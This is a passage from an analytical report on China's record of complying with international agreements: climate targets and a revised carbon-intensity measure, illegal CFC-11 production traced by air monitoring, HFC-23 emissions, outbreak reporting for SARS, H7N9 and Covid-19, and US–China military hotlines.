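A few weeks before the Paris conference, journalists noticed that a Chinese statistical yearbook had raised the figures for past coal consumption. The 2012 figure rose by about 600 million tonnes, or 17 per cent. Statisticians had drawn on an economic census that included small firms missing from the earlier data. The economist Dabo Guan and colleagues had already shown in 2012 that the provinces' own figures implied 1.4 billion tonnes more CO2 for 2010 than the national figures. The correction raised China's reported emissions at an awkward time, which suggests that the statisticians were honest, although the government did not draw attention to it.

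The second revision favoured the government. Official yearly figures for 2021–25 added up to a 12.4 per cent fall in carbon intensity, and in September 2025 the environment minister, Huang Runqiu, admitted that the targets had become "more challenging". In March 2026 the new five-year plan put the fall at 17.7 per cent. Myllyvirta (2026), in *China's new carbon metric leaves Germany-sized gap in its emissions*, tried to work out what had changed. The old measure covered fossil fuels burned for energy or used as raw material for chemicals. The new one apparently adds industrial processes and leaves out fossil fuels used as raw material. Both changes increase the reported fall, because cement production fell by 30 per cent over the five years while the chemical industry grew fast.

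The changes in coverage do not fully explain the new figure. On the old measure, emissions grew by about 1,430 million tonnes between 2020 and 2025. Myllyvirta recalculated the growth with the new coverage and got 1,070 million tonnes, but the official intensity figure implies only 690 million. The remaining 380 million tonnes must come either from emissions that the new definition leaves out or from gaps in monitoring, which he thinks are most likely in the chemical industry.

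Three specialists at the Institute for Global Decarbonization Progress, a Beijing think tank, defend the new measure in Dialogue Earth's *China’s new carbon-intensity measure has not changed its climate pledges*. They argue that it gives local officials a binding reason to control emissions from cement and steel, which they could previously ignore. They add that China's progress towards its Paris pledge is measured by the full inventory it sends to the UN, which a domestic indicator can't alter. They also distrust emissions figures that outsiders calculate from intensity and growth, because statisticians revise GDP.

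These reasons justify counting cement from now on, but they don't justify applying the new measure, without publishing its definition, to a period that had already ended. The specialists themselves estimate that the fall on the old measure was 13–15 per cent, which also misses the target. CREA's *China's 15th Five-Year Plan*, from the research centre where Myllyvirta works, gives the harsher interpretation that officials met the target "by revising past data rather than ramping up efforts".

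The choice of measure could decide whether China keeps its 2030 pledge, which requires carbon intensity to fall below 35 per cent of its 2005 level. The 48.4 per cent cut reported for 2020 left intensity at 51.6 per cent of that level. On the old measure, it was about 45 per cent in 2025 and has to fall by another 23 per cent in five years, which matches the calculation in Carbon Brief's *China’s CO2 emissions have now been ‘flat or falling’ for 21 months*. On the new measure, it was about 42.5 per cent and would have to fall by another 18 per cent, slightly more than the government's target of 17 per cent.

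China's 2024 transparency report used the old definition of carbon intensity, and its next report is due by the end of 2026. If China keeps that definition, the Beijing specialists are right that the pledge has not changed. If it adopts the new one, it will have made its own target much easier halfway through, which the Paris rules allow.

### Falling emissions and new coal plants

The trend in China's actual emissions is better than the dispute over the measure suggests. Myllyvirta (2026) reports in *China's quarterly CO2 falls 3% in largest drop since Covid* that the country's CO2 emissions have been flat or falling since March 2024. They fell by 3.1 per cent year on year in the third quarter of 2026, and by about 0.5 per cent over the first nine months. Part of the recent drop comes from the crisis in the Strait of Hormuz, which cut oil supplies, but generation from solar, wind and nuclear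 power also grew by more than twice as much as electricity demand. In 2025, emissions fell by 0.5 per cent in China and rose by 2.4 per cent in the United States, according to *China's coal-fired power share falls below 50% for first time* (Chu, 2026), published in the state-run *Global Times*.

Companies in China keep building coal plants. They brought 30 gigawatts of new coal power into operation in the first half of 2026, the most for any first half since 2016, according to CREA's *Built for backup, contracted to run* (2026). They retired only 2.7 gigawatts and began building another 25.4. Coal-fired generation rose 3.4 per cent in that half-year before falling again in the summer, while grid operators left an estimated 360 terawatt-hours of wind and solar power unused. CREA blames long-term contracts that reserve much of electricity demand for coal.

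In its 2021 climate plan, China promised to reduce coal consumption in the second half of the decade, and early figures for 2026 are consistent with that. It never promised to stop building coal plants at home, but the building boom shows how divided Chinese interests are. Provinces want investment and jobs, and after the power shortages of 2021 few officials want to be short of capacity. Weiss and Wallace's theory predicts uneven compliance when domestic interests are divided, and foreign analysts could see it here because the plants are visible and their owners file permits.

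### August 2022: climate as a bargaining chip

American officials hoped to keep climate apart from other disputes. In September 2021 Wang Yi, then China's foreign minister, told the American climate envoy, John Kerry, that this would not work. He compared climate cooperation to an oasis that would turn to desert if surrounded by it. Two months later the two governments nevertheless signed a joint declaration at the Glasgow climate conference and agreed to set up a working group.

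Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan on 2–3 August 2022. On 5 August China's foreign ministry announced eight countermeasures, which included cancelling several military talks and suspending cooperation on drugs, crime and climate. This is the clearest case of linkage in China's climate record, because the visit was unrelated to emissions and suspending climate cooperation served China's Taiwan policy only by showing displeasure.

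The suspension stopped meetings between the two governments, including the first work of the new working group. China continued its climate policy and its part in UN negotiations, and sent its delegation to the conference in Egypt that November. On 14 November, Xi and President Biden met in Bali and agreed to resume the talks, a little over three months after the suspension. Progress was slow after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, but Kerry went to Beijing in July. In November the two governments agreed at Sunnylands, California, to restart the working group and to cover all greenhouse gases in their 2035 targets.

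The United States has interrupted the cooperation for longer than China has. Bilateral climate talks lapsed during Trump's first term and again after January 2025. Both times the cause was a change in American climate policy, not linkage to a dispute over another issue, but Chinese negotiators still lost their counterparts.

### After the second American withdrawal

Trump ordered a second withdrawal from the Paris Agreement on his first day back in office, and it took effect in January 2026. That month he also ordered a withdrawal from the 1992 climate convention. China stayed in both, and Chinese officials now present their country as the dependable large power in climate diplomacy while still claiming developing-country status, as they do in AI forums. At the November 2026 conference, China offered poorer countries clean energy and training, according to Eco-Business' *China courts Global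 South with climate cooperation push at COP31*.

That conference, COP31, took place in Antalya, Turkey. China negotiated partly through two blocs, BASIC (with Brazil, South Africa and India) and the Like-Minded Developing Countries. Li Gao, who led China's delegation, wanted the conference to deal with the "old problems" of weak emissions cuts and finance from developed countries, and with the "new challenges" of protectionism, according to Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 12 November 2026* (2026). The complaint about protectionism is largely about the European Union's carbon border charge on imports such as steel and cement. China has a commercial interest in removing that charge and in the "free flow" of clean technology, which Chinese firms dominate.

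COP31 ended on 22 November, two days late, without adopting the "Antalya pact", the text meant to sum up the conference's political message. At least 32 countries, including the EU and Britain, rejected it because it did not mention fossil fuels (Carbon Brief, *Who is to blame for COP31 'failure'?*, 2026). Governments did adopt decisions on many other items.

Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the EU for insisting on a roadmap away from fossil fuels. They write for Third World Network, an advocacy group that usually sides with developing countries, and they rely on unnamed sources. But they also report that the Like-Minded bloc, which includes China, was among the groups that opposed the roadmap. China's membership is only weak evidence of what its own delegates demanded.

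In the opening session, the Chinese delegation said a signal of solidarity mattered more than "specific problems". After the conference, Li expressed deep disappointment and warned against mutual recriminations, according to Global Times' *Chinese environmental official expresses 'deep disappointment' as COP31 ends without major deal* (2026). This fits a government that wants the UN process to continue but not to become much stricter. On 19 November, while delegates were still arguing in Antalya, Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin agreed at a Pacific summit to increase supplies of refined oil products.

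### The five questions

1. Did China join? Yes. It has been a party to the convention since the beginning and to the Paris Agreement since 2016, and it has never left either. The United States has left Paris twice.
2. Did it try to change the rules? Partly. It defended the division of 1992 for two decades, then helped to replace it with rules for all countries, and it won protections for sovereignty in the wording. It did this through ordinary negotiations.
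3. Did it keep its promises? Partly. It met its 2020 targets and reached its wind and solar target early, mostly with promises that matched its own plans. It missed the 2025 intensity target on either measure, and it narrowed the gap by changing the measure.
4. Did it accept outside checking? Partly. Foreign experts review its reports, and analysts can compare its figures on fuel, trade and industrial output with one another. But the figures are China's own, some arrive years late, and the definition behind the most important one is unpublished.
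5. Did the arrangement survive political crises? Partly. The UN process continued through the dispute over Taiwan and both American withdrawals. The bilateral talks stopped for three months in 2022, resumed, and then lapsed when the American government lost interest.

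## Ozone protection: a banned gas traced to eastern China

Reviewers of China's carbon dioxide figures depend mostly on what China reports, but scientists can check its reports on ozone-depleting gases against measurements of the air. In 2018 and 2019, they found that someone in eastern China was making a gas that every country had agreed to ban.

The ozone layer, 10 to 50 kilometres up, absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers once put in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam, drift up to it and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. Governments agreed in the 1987 Montreal Protocol to phase out CFCs, and every UN member state has since ratified the treaty.

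### A timetable, a fund and a trade barrier

For each gas, the protocol sets dates by which a country must freeze, cut and end its production and consumption. Industrialised countries had to stop making CFCs by 1996, and developing countries by 2010. Each government reports its production, imports and exports every year.

Under amendments agreed in London in 1990, industrialised countries also pay into a Multilateral Fund, which covers developing countries' costs of switching to other chemicals. To get the money, a government has to submit a plan and report its data. Members may not trade the controlled gases, or products containing them, with countries outside the treaty.

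Chinese ministries disagreed about joining the treaty, as Zhao and Ortolano describe in *The Chinese Government's Role in Implementing Multilateral Environmental Agreements*. The chemical ministry worried about its new CFC factories and the planning commission about economic growth. The light industry ministry, which supervised refrigerator makers, wanted to join because the treaty's trade rules would otherwise shut their products out of foreign markets. The ministries eventually agreed that China would stay out until the treaty offered financial and technical help. China and India then lobbied for a fund, and China ratified in June 1991, a year after the London meeting created one.

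This matches what Kastner and colleagues call hold-up. The treaty could not work without China, the developing world's largest producer of these gases, so Chinese negotiators could demand payment. But the trade barrier made staying out expensive, and once they had the fund, they had little reason to hold out for more.

China missed its own voluntary targets for 1996, revised its methods, and met the treaty's first binding limit in 1999. It officially ended nearly all CFC production in 2007, more than two years early. It moved more slowly on chemicals for which it lacked substitutes. Farm and tobacco officials wanted to keep the pesticide methyl bromide, so China waited until 2003 to accept the 1992 amendment that controlled it. The United States also protected its farmers, obtaining exemptions for methyl bromide for about a decade after its own 2005 deadline.

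### A decline that slowed

CFC-11 makes the bubbles in rigid insulating foam. After 2010 the only expected source was slow leakage from old foam and equipment, so the gas's concentration in the air should have fallen faster each year. But *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) found that the decline slowed by about half after 2012.

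Researchers had two clues to where the gas was coming from. The gap in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown by 50 per cent, which pointed to a northern source. Autumn air rich in CFC-11 at the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii had also begun to carry more of the industrial gases typical of eastern Asia.

A simple model of the atmosphere put CFC-11 emissions 13,000 tonnes a year above their 2002–2012 average, an increase of 25 per cent. There was roughly a two-in-three chance that the true figure lay within 5,000 tonnes of that estimate. Changes in high-altitude winds might account for up to half of the increase. But no simulation with constant emissions reproduced the growing difference in CFC-11 concentration between the hemispheres, so Montzka and colleagues concluded that someone was probably making the gas without reporting it.

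The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaigning organisation, then contacted Chinese foam companies through online marketplaces. Of the 21 that answered, 18 admitted using CFC-11, according to Caixin's *China Continues to Dispute Mounting CFC Pollution Evidence* (2019). Staff at a factory in Hebei province said they got tips about inspections and hid the materials. EIA's *Blowing It* (2018) argued that CFC-11 use was widespread in the industry. The companies that answered are not a representative sample, but EIA later tested foam from three Chinese firms and found CFC-11 in all of it.

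*China's enforcement of international environmental agreements* (Yang, 2024) summarises EIA's explanation that the motive was profit. In this account, new Chinese building standards and the start of the treaty's phase-out of HCFC-141b, the legal substitute, had driven up its price, which made it profitable to use the banned gas instead.

### Tracing the gas by the wind

Hawaii is too far from Asia for its measurements to show which country the gas came from. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) uses measurements from much closer stations, at Gosan on the South Korean island of Jeju and on the Japanese island of Hateruma.

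Instruments there sample the air many times a day. Clean ocean air gives a steady background reading, and polluted air shows up as a spike above it. A computer model uses weather records to work out where the air in each spike had been over the previous days, and how much a tonne of gas released at each place would have raised the reading. Analysts start with a rough estimate of emissions at each place and adjust it until the model reproduces the measured spikes as closely as possible. A single spike gives little information about the source, but years of spikes carried on different winds narrow it down.

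Four research groups did this with different models. Together they estimated that eastern China emitted about 7,000 (±3,000) tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. This increase was at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise and came mainly from Shandong and Hebei provinces. The groups could not locate the sources more precisely.

Two Chinese specialists raised objections in Caixin. Yao Bo of the China Meteorological Administration thought there were too few stations and that the estimate could be off by nearly half. The team had already published a similar uncertainty, and the estimate could be too low as well as too high. Hu Jianxin of Peking University asked where so much gas could have gone. He reasoned that only about a tenth of the CFC-11 in foam escapes when the foam is made, so 7,000 tonnes of emissions implied 70,000 tonnes of illegal use, more than China's quota for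 the legal substitute.

Hu's argument depends on that one-tenth. Industry estimates cited in *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2021) suggest that 17 to 50 per cent of the gas escapes during foam blowing, and that total production was perhaps two to four times the extra emissions. That would put production in eastern China at 14,000 to 28,000 tonnes a year, which is large for a hidden industry but possible.

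### The emissions fall again

NOAA's *Factsheet for two papers that will appear in Nature* (2021), from the American agency that runs one of the two global measuring networks, gives these estimates, in thousands of tonnes a year:

| Period | World | Eastern China |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56 ± 10 | 7.2 ± 1.5 |
| 2014–2017 | 70 ± 10 | 15 ± 4 |
| 2019 | 52 ± 10 | 5 ± 1 |

Changes in world CFC-11 emissions are better established than the totals. Much of the uncertainty in the totals comes from not knowing exactly how long the gas survives in the air, which shifts every year's figure in the same direction. World emissions fell by 17,000 tonnes, plus or minus 7,000. Eastern China accounted for about 60 per cent of the fall, with a range of 30 to 90 per cent. Nobody has located the rest, because the monitoring networks leave much of the world uncovered.

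The second of the two *Nature* papers also tracked two gases linked to CFC-11 production. Carbon tetrachloride is the raw material for CFC-11, and factories usually make CFC-12 alongside it. Emissions of both gases from eastern China were higher than expected after 2013, then fell a year or two before CFC-11 emissions did. Demolishing old buildings would not have released them in this pattern, so the pattern is strong evidence of new production.

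Publicity may not fully explain why the illegal production fell. Production seems to have declined during 2017 and 2018, so part of the decline may have come before the first *Nature* paper appeared in May 2018. Montzka and colleagues credit increased enforcement after 2017, in China and elsewhere, and rule out the pandemic because emissions had already fallen by the end of 2019. The illegal foam remains in walls and appliances and holds between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes of CFC-11, which will leak out over decades.

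### Denial and inspections

Chinese officials admitted to isolated crimes but denied that the problem was large. At a treaty meeting in July 2018, Chinese delegates praised the scientific paper and denounced EIA's report as "baseless accusations". According to Yang, who attended that meeting, they acknowledged in November that China's monitoring system was "extremely weak". Yet Hou (2019) reports in *Efforts to clamp out ozone-depleting substances* that in May 2019, after Rigby's team published, a centre under the environment ministry called significant use of CFC-11 "impossible".

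China's enforcement was more serious than its statements. According to China's own account, circulated as UNEP's *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (2019), officials inspected 1,172 companies in autumn 2018 and fined six of them a total of 1.4 million yuan, about $200,000. They also destroyed three hidden CFC-11 factories, one of them behind a seafood workshop in Liaoning province. By October 2019 police had arrested two suspects in one case and were pursuing others, but no court had reached a verdict.

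The ministry also targeted the raw material, carbon tetrachloride. It sent teams to watch all 16 companies that produce the chemical as a by-product and ordered them to install meters. In 2024 the government raised the penalties. China built stations in 2021 to monitor these gases in the air, according to *China's work progress on HFC-23 emission control*, a set of slides by the ministry's cooperation centre, FECO.

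Inspectors found only about 43 tonnes of finished CFC-11 in the three factories, a tiny fraction of what the measurements implied. Either most producers had already stopped or the inspectors missed them. The scientific dispute ended better, with Yao joining Montzka and Rigby as an author of the treaty's own assessment, *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11* (Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues, 2021), and Hu serving on its advisory group.

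### Breach by firms, breach by the state

The protocol binds governments, so illegal production on Chinese territory put China in breach regardless of who was responsible. CIRES, a research institute in Colorado whose scientists worked on the papers, called the breach the protocol's first known substantive violation. But predicting Chinese conduct requires knowing whether the government ordered the breach, tolerated it or missed it.

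No public evidence suggests that the Chinese government ordered the breach. The known producers were small, hid from inspectors, and competed with licensed companies that the state had subsidised to switch away from CFC-11. Yang points out that regulators closely watched about 50 legal producers but not the thousands of small foam makers. The regulators did not expect CFC-11 to return and had no equipment to detect it in blended chemicals.

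But ignorance is only part of the explanation. In 2015 inspectors in Shandong found that a single company had made 1,102 tonnes of CFC-11 in under a year. In 2017 a provincial compliance official wrote in a trade journal that many Shandong firms were illegally buying or using CFC-11 because it was cheap to produce and the risk of punishment was low. Local officials knew of a serious problem before foreign scientists published anything, and the national government either did not hear of it or did not act on it, which looks like negligence.

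Weiss and Wallace warn that outsiders struggle to tell bad faith from weak control. Here the measurements helped, because they showed emissions falling quickly once the central government tried to stop them. Enforcement was also easier in this case because the offenders had little political influence, the Party's survival did not depend on cheap foam production, and Japan had hinted at the July 2018 meeting that continued violations would make it harder to keep paying into the fund. American authorities also struggled with private cheating in the 1990s, when smugglers brought large quantities of CFCs into the United States after its ban.

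### HFC-23: a by-product of legal factories

Emissions of trifluoromethane, or HFC-23, are harder to blame on hidden workshops, because the gas forms when factories make HCFC-22, a refrigerant and a raw material for non-stick plastics. HFC-23 does little damage to ozone, but over a century a tonne of it warms the climate more than 14,000 times as much as a tonne of CO2. The protocol's 2016 Kigali Amendment requires governments to ensure that factories destroy it "to the extent practicable". China accepted the amendment in 2021 and banned factories from releasing the gas directly, starting that September.

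China reported steep cuts in HFC-23 emissions from 2015, but air measurements did not match its reports. Scientists using the Gosan data reported in 2023 that emissions from eastern China had risen from about 5,000 tonnes in 2008 to 9,500 in 2019, and that known HCFC-22 factories were a more likely source than secret ones. In 2024 an international team estimated global emissions at 14,000 tonnes in 2023, down from a peak of about 17,000 in 2019. The 2023 figure was still about five times what governments had reported for 2021, and emissions from eastern China also remained well above reported levels. Leaks from other industrial processes might explain a small part of the gap.

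These findings do not show that officials falsified anything, since they may have passed on what factories told them. But the government licenses these factories, and it paid many of them to destroy the gas. If the factories switched off their incinerators or overstated their results, regulators were far better equipped to find out than they were with foam makers. In January 2024 the ministry published a draft standard for measuring and verifying HFC-23 at the factories, but it had not issued the final version by that October, according to IGSD (2024), an environmental law institute. At that autumn's treaty meeting, the United States proposed a decision on HFC-23, China tabled its own draft, and the parties agreed on a compromise.

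### Why checking from outside worked

CFC-11 has no natural source and stays in the air for about half a century, so every station on Earth eventually detects it. The treaty had already cut reported production to almost nothing, so any rise was suspicious, whereas a secret source of CO2 could go unnoticed among large legal ones. South Korea and Japan happened to lie downwind and had been measuring the gas for years before anyone accused China. The data came from two independent networks, so the findings were hard to dismiss as American politics.

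Even so, the system took about five years to expose the cheating, and it could not identify the factories responsible, which was left to EIA's investigators and Chinese police. The two stations also detect little of the emissions from western and southern China. In 2024 the parties approved $400,000 to assess sites for new stations, but in 2025 the Trump administration proposed ending funding for the NOAA laboratory that made the original discovery. This kind of monitoring would be hard to apply to AI, because training a model releases nothing comparable for a neighbour to measure.

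### The five questions

1. Did China join? Yes. It ratified in 1991, once the treaty included a fund, and later accepted the Kigali Amendment, though it took eleven years to accept the controls on methyl bromide.
2. Did it try to change the rules? Partly. It bargained for money before joining and has since argued over wording through the ordinary procedures.
3. Did it keep its promises? Partly. It ended most production of CFCs on time, with foreign money, and corrected a serious breach by private firms. Its reported cuts in HFC-23 do not match the measurements.
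4. Did it accept outside checking? Yes. Foreigners measure emissions from eastern China without asking permission, and Chinese scientists joined the international assessment after first doubting its methods. Geography gave the government little choice, and it still controls access to the factories.
5. Did the arrangement survive political crises? Yes. Meetings, payments and shared research continued through the trade war and the 2022 dispute over Taiwan.

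## Emergency warnings: disease outbreaks and military hotlines

Scientists took about five years to expose the illegal production of CFC-11, and the Montreal Protocol survived the delay. Governments may have only days to respond to a new virus, or hours after two military aircraft collide. China has accepted a legal duty to warn other countries of dangerous outbreaks, and it has set up hotlines and agreed on rules of conduct with the American military.

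### The 24-hour duty

The International Health Regulations bind 196 countries, including China and the United States. A government must assess any unusual outbreak on its territory and notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of that assessment if the outbreak could become an international emergency. An outbreak meets this test if it satisfies at least two of four criteria: it is serious, it is unusual, it could spread abroad, and it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. For a few diseases, including any new type of human influenza, governments must report even a single case.

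The WHO can also act on news stories and rumours. If it asks a government to verify one, the government must respond within 24 hours, according to the Congressional Research Service's chronology *COVID-19 and China* (2020).

A government can postpone the first deadline by prolonging its assessment, because the 24 hours start when officials finish assessing, not when the first patient falls ill. The United States, India and New Zealand proposed a 48-hour limit on the assessment itself (WHO, 2023). Governments adopted other amendments in 2024, which the United States rejected a year later.

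### SARS, 2002–03

The older International Health Regulations required governments to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever. Governments had been revising them for about a decade when SARS, a severe new pneumonia, pushed them to finish in 2005, according to the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response's *How an outbreak became a pandemic* (2021).

The first known SARS patient fell ill in Guangdong province on 16 November 2002. Local doctors noticed the disease within weeks, and by 20 January 2003 the health ministry in Beijing had sent experts. According to the political scientist Yanzhong Huang in the Institute of Medicine's *Learning from SARS* (2004), the experts' report reached the provincial health bureau on 27 January marked "top secret", and for three days nobody with the authority to open it was available. Under Chinese secrecy rules, an outbreak was a state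 secret until the ministry announced it, so Guangdong's officials couldn't warn other provinces or Hong Kong.

On 11 February, after rumours had spread by text message, Chinese officials reported 305 cases and five deaths to the public and the WHO. They also said the outbreak was coming under control, according to WHO's *Acute respiratory syndrome* (2003). Ten days later, an infected doctor from Guangdong checked into a Hong Kong hotel, and other guests carried the virus to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada. Provincial propaganda officials stopped press coverage again on 23 February, shortly before the annual session of the national legislature. WHO experts had to wait until 2 April for permission to visit Guangdong.

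Officials also deceived one another. Beijing's city government hid the scale of its outbreak from the Party leadership, and military hospitals withheld their figures from the health ministry. In April a retired army surgeon, Jiang Yanyong, accused the health minister of lying, and *Time* magazine published his account. A week later, a WHO team estimated that Beijing might have 200 cases when the official figure was 37, according to WHO's *Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS)* (2003). On 20 April the government announced 339 previously undisclosed cases, and the Party dismissed the health minister and Beijing's mayor. SARS eventually killed 774 people worldwide.

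### H7N9, 2013

A Shanghai hospital admitted the first known patient with H7N9 bird flu on 21 February 2013. Five days later, a doctor noticed that the patient and a later case were related, and at 2:30 in the morning the hospital telephoned the local disease control centre, whose staff came to take samples before dawn. A Shanghai laboratory identified a new influenza virus on 22 March, and the national disease control centre, China CDC, confirmed it on 29 March. The government notified the WHO on 31 March, according to *Emergence of Avian Influenza A(H7N9) Virus Causing Severe Human Illness* (2013), an American health agency report. Chinese scientists put the virus's complete genetic sequence in a public database the same day. They also sent samples to foreign laboratories, and in April the government invited a joint mission with the WHO and foreign experts, as *A ten-year China-US laboratory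 collaboration* recounts.

This was a great improvement on SARS, but H7N9 was an easier test. The virus did not spread readily between people, so announcing it did not mean closing a city. The laboratory result came five days after the national legislature's session had ended, so officials did not have to decide whether to announce an outbreak during it. The rules were also clearer, because governments must always report a new human influenza.

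### Covid-19, 2019–20

By the official account, the first Covid-19 patient fell ill in Wuhan on 8 December 2019. On 27 December a hospital reported a suspicious cluster, and a commercial laboratory found a new coronavirus in a patient's sample. The city's health commission sent hospitals two urgent notices on 30 December, and staff leaked them within minutes. After SARS, China had built an online system so that hospitals could alert Beijing directly. Yet China CDC's director learned of the outbreak from social media, according to Oxford University Press' *A chronology of the COVID-19 outbreak in Wuhan, China* (2024), adapted from a book by the political scientist Dali Yang.

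On 31 December Wuhan publicly announced 27 cases. The WHO's headquarters learned of the outbreak that day from ProMED, an American mailing list that had circulated a translated Chinese news story. The WHO's Beijing office asked for verification on 1 January, and Chinese officials briefed it on 3 January, later than the 24-hour rule allows. China apparently never sent an unprompted notification.

| | SARS | H7N9 | Covid-19 |
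|---|---|---|---|
| First known patient | 16 November 2002 | 21 February 2013 | 8 December 2019 |
| Government informs the WHO | 11 February 2003 | 31 March 2013 | 3 January 2020, after a request |
| Days between the two | 87 | 38 | 26 |
| Genome public | April 2003, first from laboratories abroad | 31 March 2013 | 11 January 2020 |

The intervals are only roughly comparable, because the H7N9 count starts from a hospital admission and the other two from the start of illness. Still, Chinese officials informed the WHO of Covid-19 sooner than of either earlier disease. *Early Surveillance and Public Health Emergency Responses Between Novel Coronavirus Disease 2019* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) finds that scientists identified the new coronavirus in 12 days, compared with 31 for H7N9, but that the government took 14 days to launch an emergency response to Covid-19, compared with four for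 H7N9. *SARS to novel coronavirus*, a commentary from early 2020, called China's information sharing "rapid and effective", which was fair about the first alert and the genome but not about the information officials were still withholding.

### Local and central delay

Local officials mostly hid the number of patients. Wuhan's health commission forbade hospitals to release information, and police reprimanded at least eight people for spreading rumours. They also reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned his former classmates and who later died of the disease. Under the city's criteria, most patients without a link to one seafood market did not count as cases. On 9 January two cases that a hospital had reported disappeared from the national reporting system. The commission issued no updates during the city's annual political meetings and reported no new infections during most of the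 provincial meetings, which ended on 17 January. British researchers later estimated that 1,723 people in Wuhan had developed symptoms by 12 January, when the official total was 41. Hospitals also hid infections among their own staff from a visiting team of national experts.

As a result, the central government knew less than it should have, but it also caused delays itself. According to PBS's *A Timeline of China's Response in the First Days of COVID-19*, the National Health Commission sped up the first announcement by instructing Wuhan to make it. But the next day, one of the commission's officials told the Wuhan Institute of Virology not to release any results. The institute sequenced nearly the whole genome on 2 January, but no sequence was public until 11 January, when a team in Shanghai posted its own. China CDC shared its version within hours. The authorities later ordered the Shanghai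 laboratory to close for "rectification".

The central government's worst delay was in confirming that the disease spread between people. On 13 January Thailand confirmed the first case outside China, in a traveller from Wuhan. The next day the head of the National Health Commission warned provincial officials in a confidential teleconference that the disease had become much more likely to spread. On 15 January China CDC secretly raised its emergency response to the highest level, but the commission told the WHO that day that the risk of sustained transmission between people was low. The government did not publicly confirm transmission between people until 20 January, ten days into the busiest travel season of the year, and sealed off Wuhan on 23 January. One modelling study estimated that decisive measures two weeks earlier could have prevented 86 per cent of China's cases.

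Huang, in *China's Public Health Response to the COVID-19 Outbreak*, attributes most of the early failure to local officials, partly because the Party dismissed leaders in Wuhan and Hubei but nobody senior in Beijing. The dismissals are weak evidence, since the national leadership chooses whom to dismiss. Wuhan's mayor said on television that the law barred him from disclosing the outbreak without permission from above. The Independent Panel, which the WHO set up, concluded that both local and national authorities could have acted "more forcefully", as quoted in The Week's *Independent panel slams China and WHO over Covid-19 response*.

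### The missing data

In early 2021 China allowed a joint mission with the WHO to study the origin of the COVID-19 virus. That July it rejected the WHO's plan for a second phase, which would have included audits of Wuhan's laboratories. In 2023 Chinese scientists briefly posted genetic data from swabs taken at the city's seafood market three years earlier, then withdrew it.

In June 2025 the WHO's expert group on the origins of new diseases concluded that the weight of the evidence suggested the virus had come from animals, either directly from bats or through another species. WHO (2025) lists what China had not shared despite requests:

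- hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients
- details of the animals on sale in Wuhan's markets
- information about the work and safety conditions in Wuhan's laboratories

The group's chair, Marietjie Venter, said that without such data the experts couldn't evaluate whether a laboratory accident was the cause, according to Global News. Other governments also withheld evidence. The WHO's director-general said he had asked for foreign intelligence reports on the virus's origin and had not received them, according to CIDRAP's *WHO adds XFG to SARS-CoV-2 variants under monitoring*.

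The Chinese government had set out its position before the experts reported. In 2020 it described its disclosures as "timely, open and transparent", a phrase quoted in CNN's *The Wuhan files*. In a white paper of April 2025, it repeated that it had shared its data with the WHO and argued that the search for the origin should move to the United States, but it did not supply the missing items. If those items supported an animal origin, releasing them would help China's case. Officials may be withholding them because they are damaging, or only because handing over laboratory records would look like an admission of guilt.

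### From a collision to a code

On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane about 110 kilometres from Hainan, an island in southern China. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged EP-3 landed on Hainan. About twelve hours passed before a senior Chinese official met the American ambassador, although a hotline between the two presidents had existed since 1998. China held the 24 crew members for eleven days, until the United States sent a letter saying it was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and the unauthorised landing.

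China and the United States opened a line between their defence ministries in 2008. In April 2014 China and about twenty other countries adopted the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, at a naval meeting in the Chinese port of Qingdao. The code sets standard radio phrases and signals for ships and lists alarming acts that captains should avoid, such as aiming weapons or fire-control radar at another ship. It is voluntary and does not cover coastguards, which are responsible for much of the confrontation in the South China Sea. That November the two countries added their own rules for encounters between their ships, and in 2015 they extended these to aircraft.

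Naval crews on both sides have used the radio phrases routinely. Compliance in the air was worse. In October 2023 the Pentagon reported more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft over the previous two years, more than in the decade before. The count comes only from the Pentagon, and China objects to the flights themselves, but American officials released videos of some of the intercepts. They reported that such intercepts fell sharply after Xi and Biden met in November 2023. If they are right, Chinese commanders could have restrained their pilots earlier.

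### Calls that nobody answered

After Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022, China cancelled planned talks between regional commanders, talks between defence officials, and meetings on safety at sea. It did not formally close the military hotline, and the two defence ministers met in Cambodia that November. On 4 February 2023, immediately after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the ministers, and China refused. Five days later, a Chinese defence ministry spokesman said the United States had "failed to create a proper atmosphere" for dialogue, according to The Washington Times (2023).

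Xi and Biden agreed to restore military contacts when they met in November 2023. Senior officers spoke that December, defence officials met in January 2024, and the regional commanders held a call in September, 25 months after the suspension. Climate talks had resumed about three months after the suspension. In 2026 the two governments added a memorandum on military communications.

The United States has also cut military contacts to show displeasure, suspending them after the Tiananmen crackdown in 1989 and restricting them after the 2001 collision. Chinese generals have answered when it suited them. In October 2020 and January 2021, China's top general took calls from his American counterpart, Mark Milley, who wanted to assure him that the United States was not about to attack.

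American officials tend to think a hotline is most useful when relations are worst, while Chinese officials more often see military contact as something that good relations make possible. Chinese officials also argue that the danger comes from American ships and aircraft operating close to China, and that the Americans could remove it by leaving. American officials say Chinese counterparts have compared hotlines to seat belts for speeding drivers. American commanders might send more patrols if both militaries could reliably defuse an accident, while uncertainty about what would follow a collision may make them cautious.

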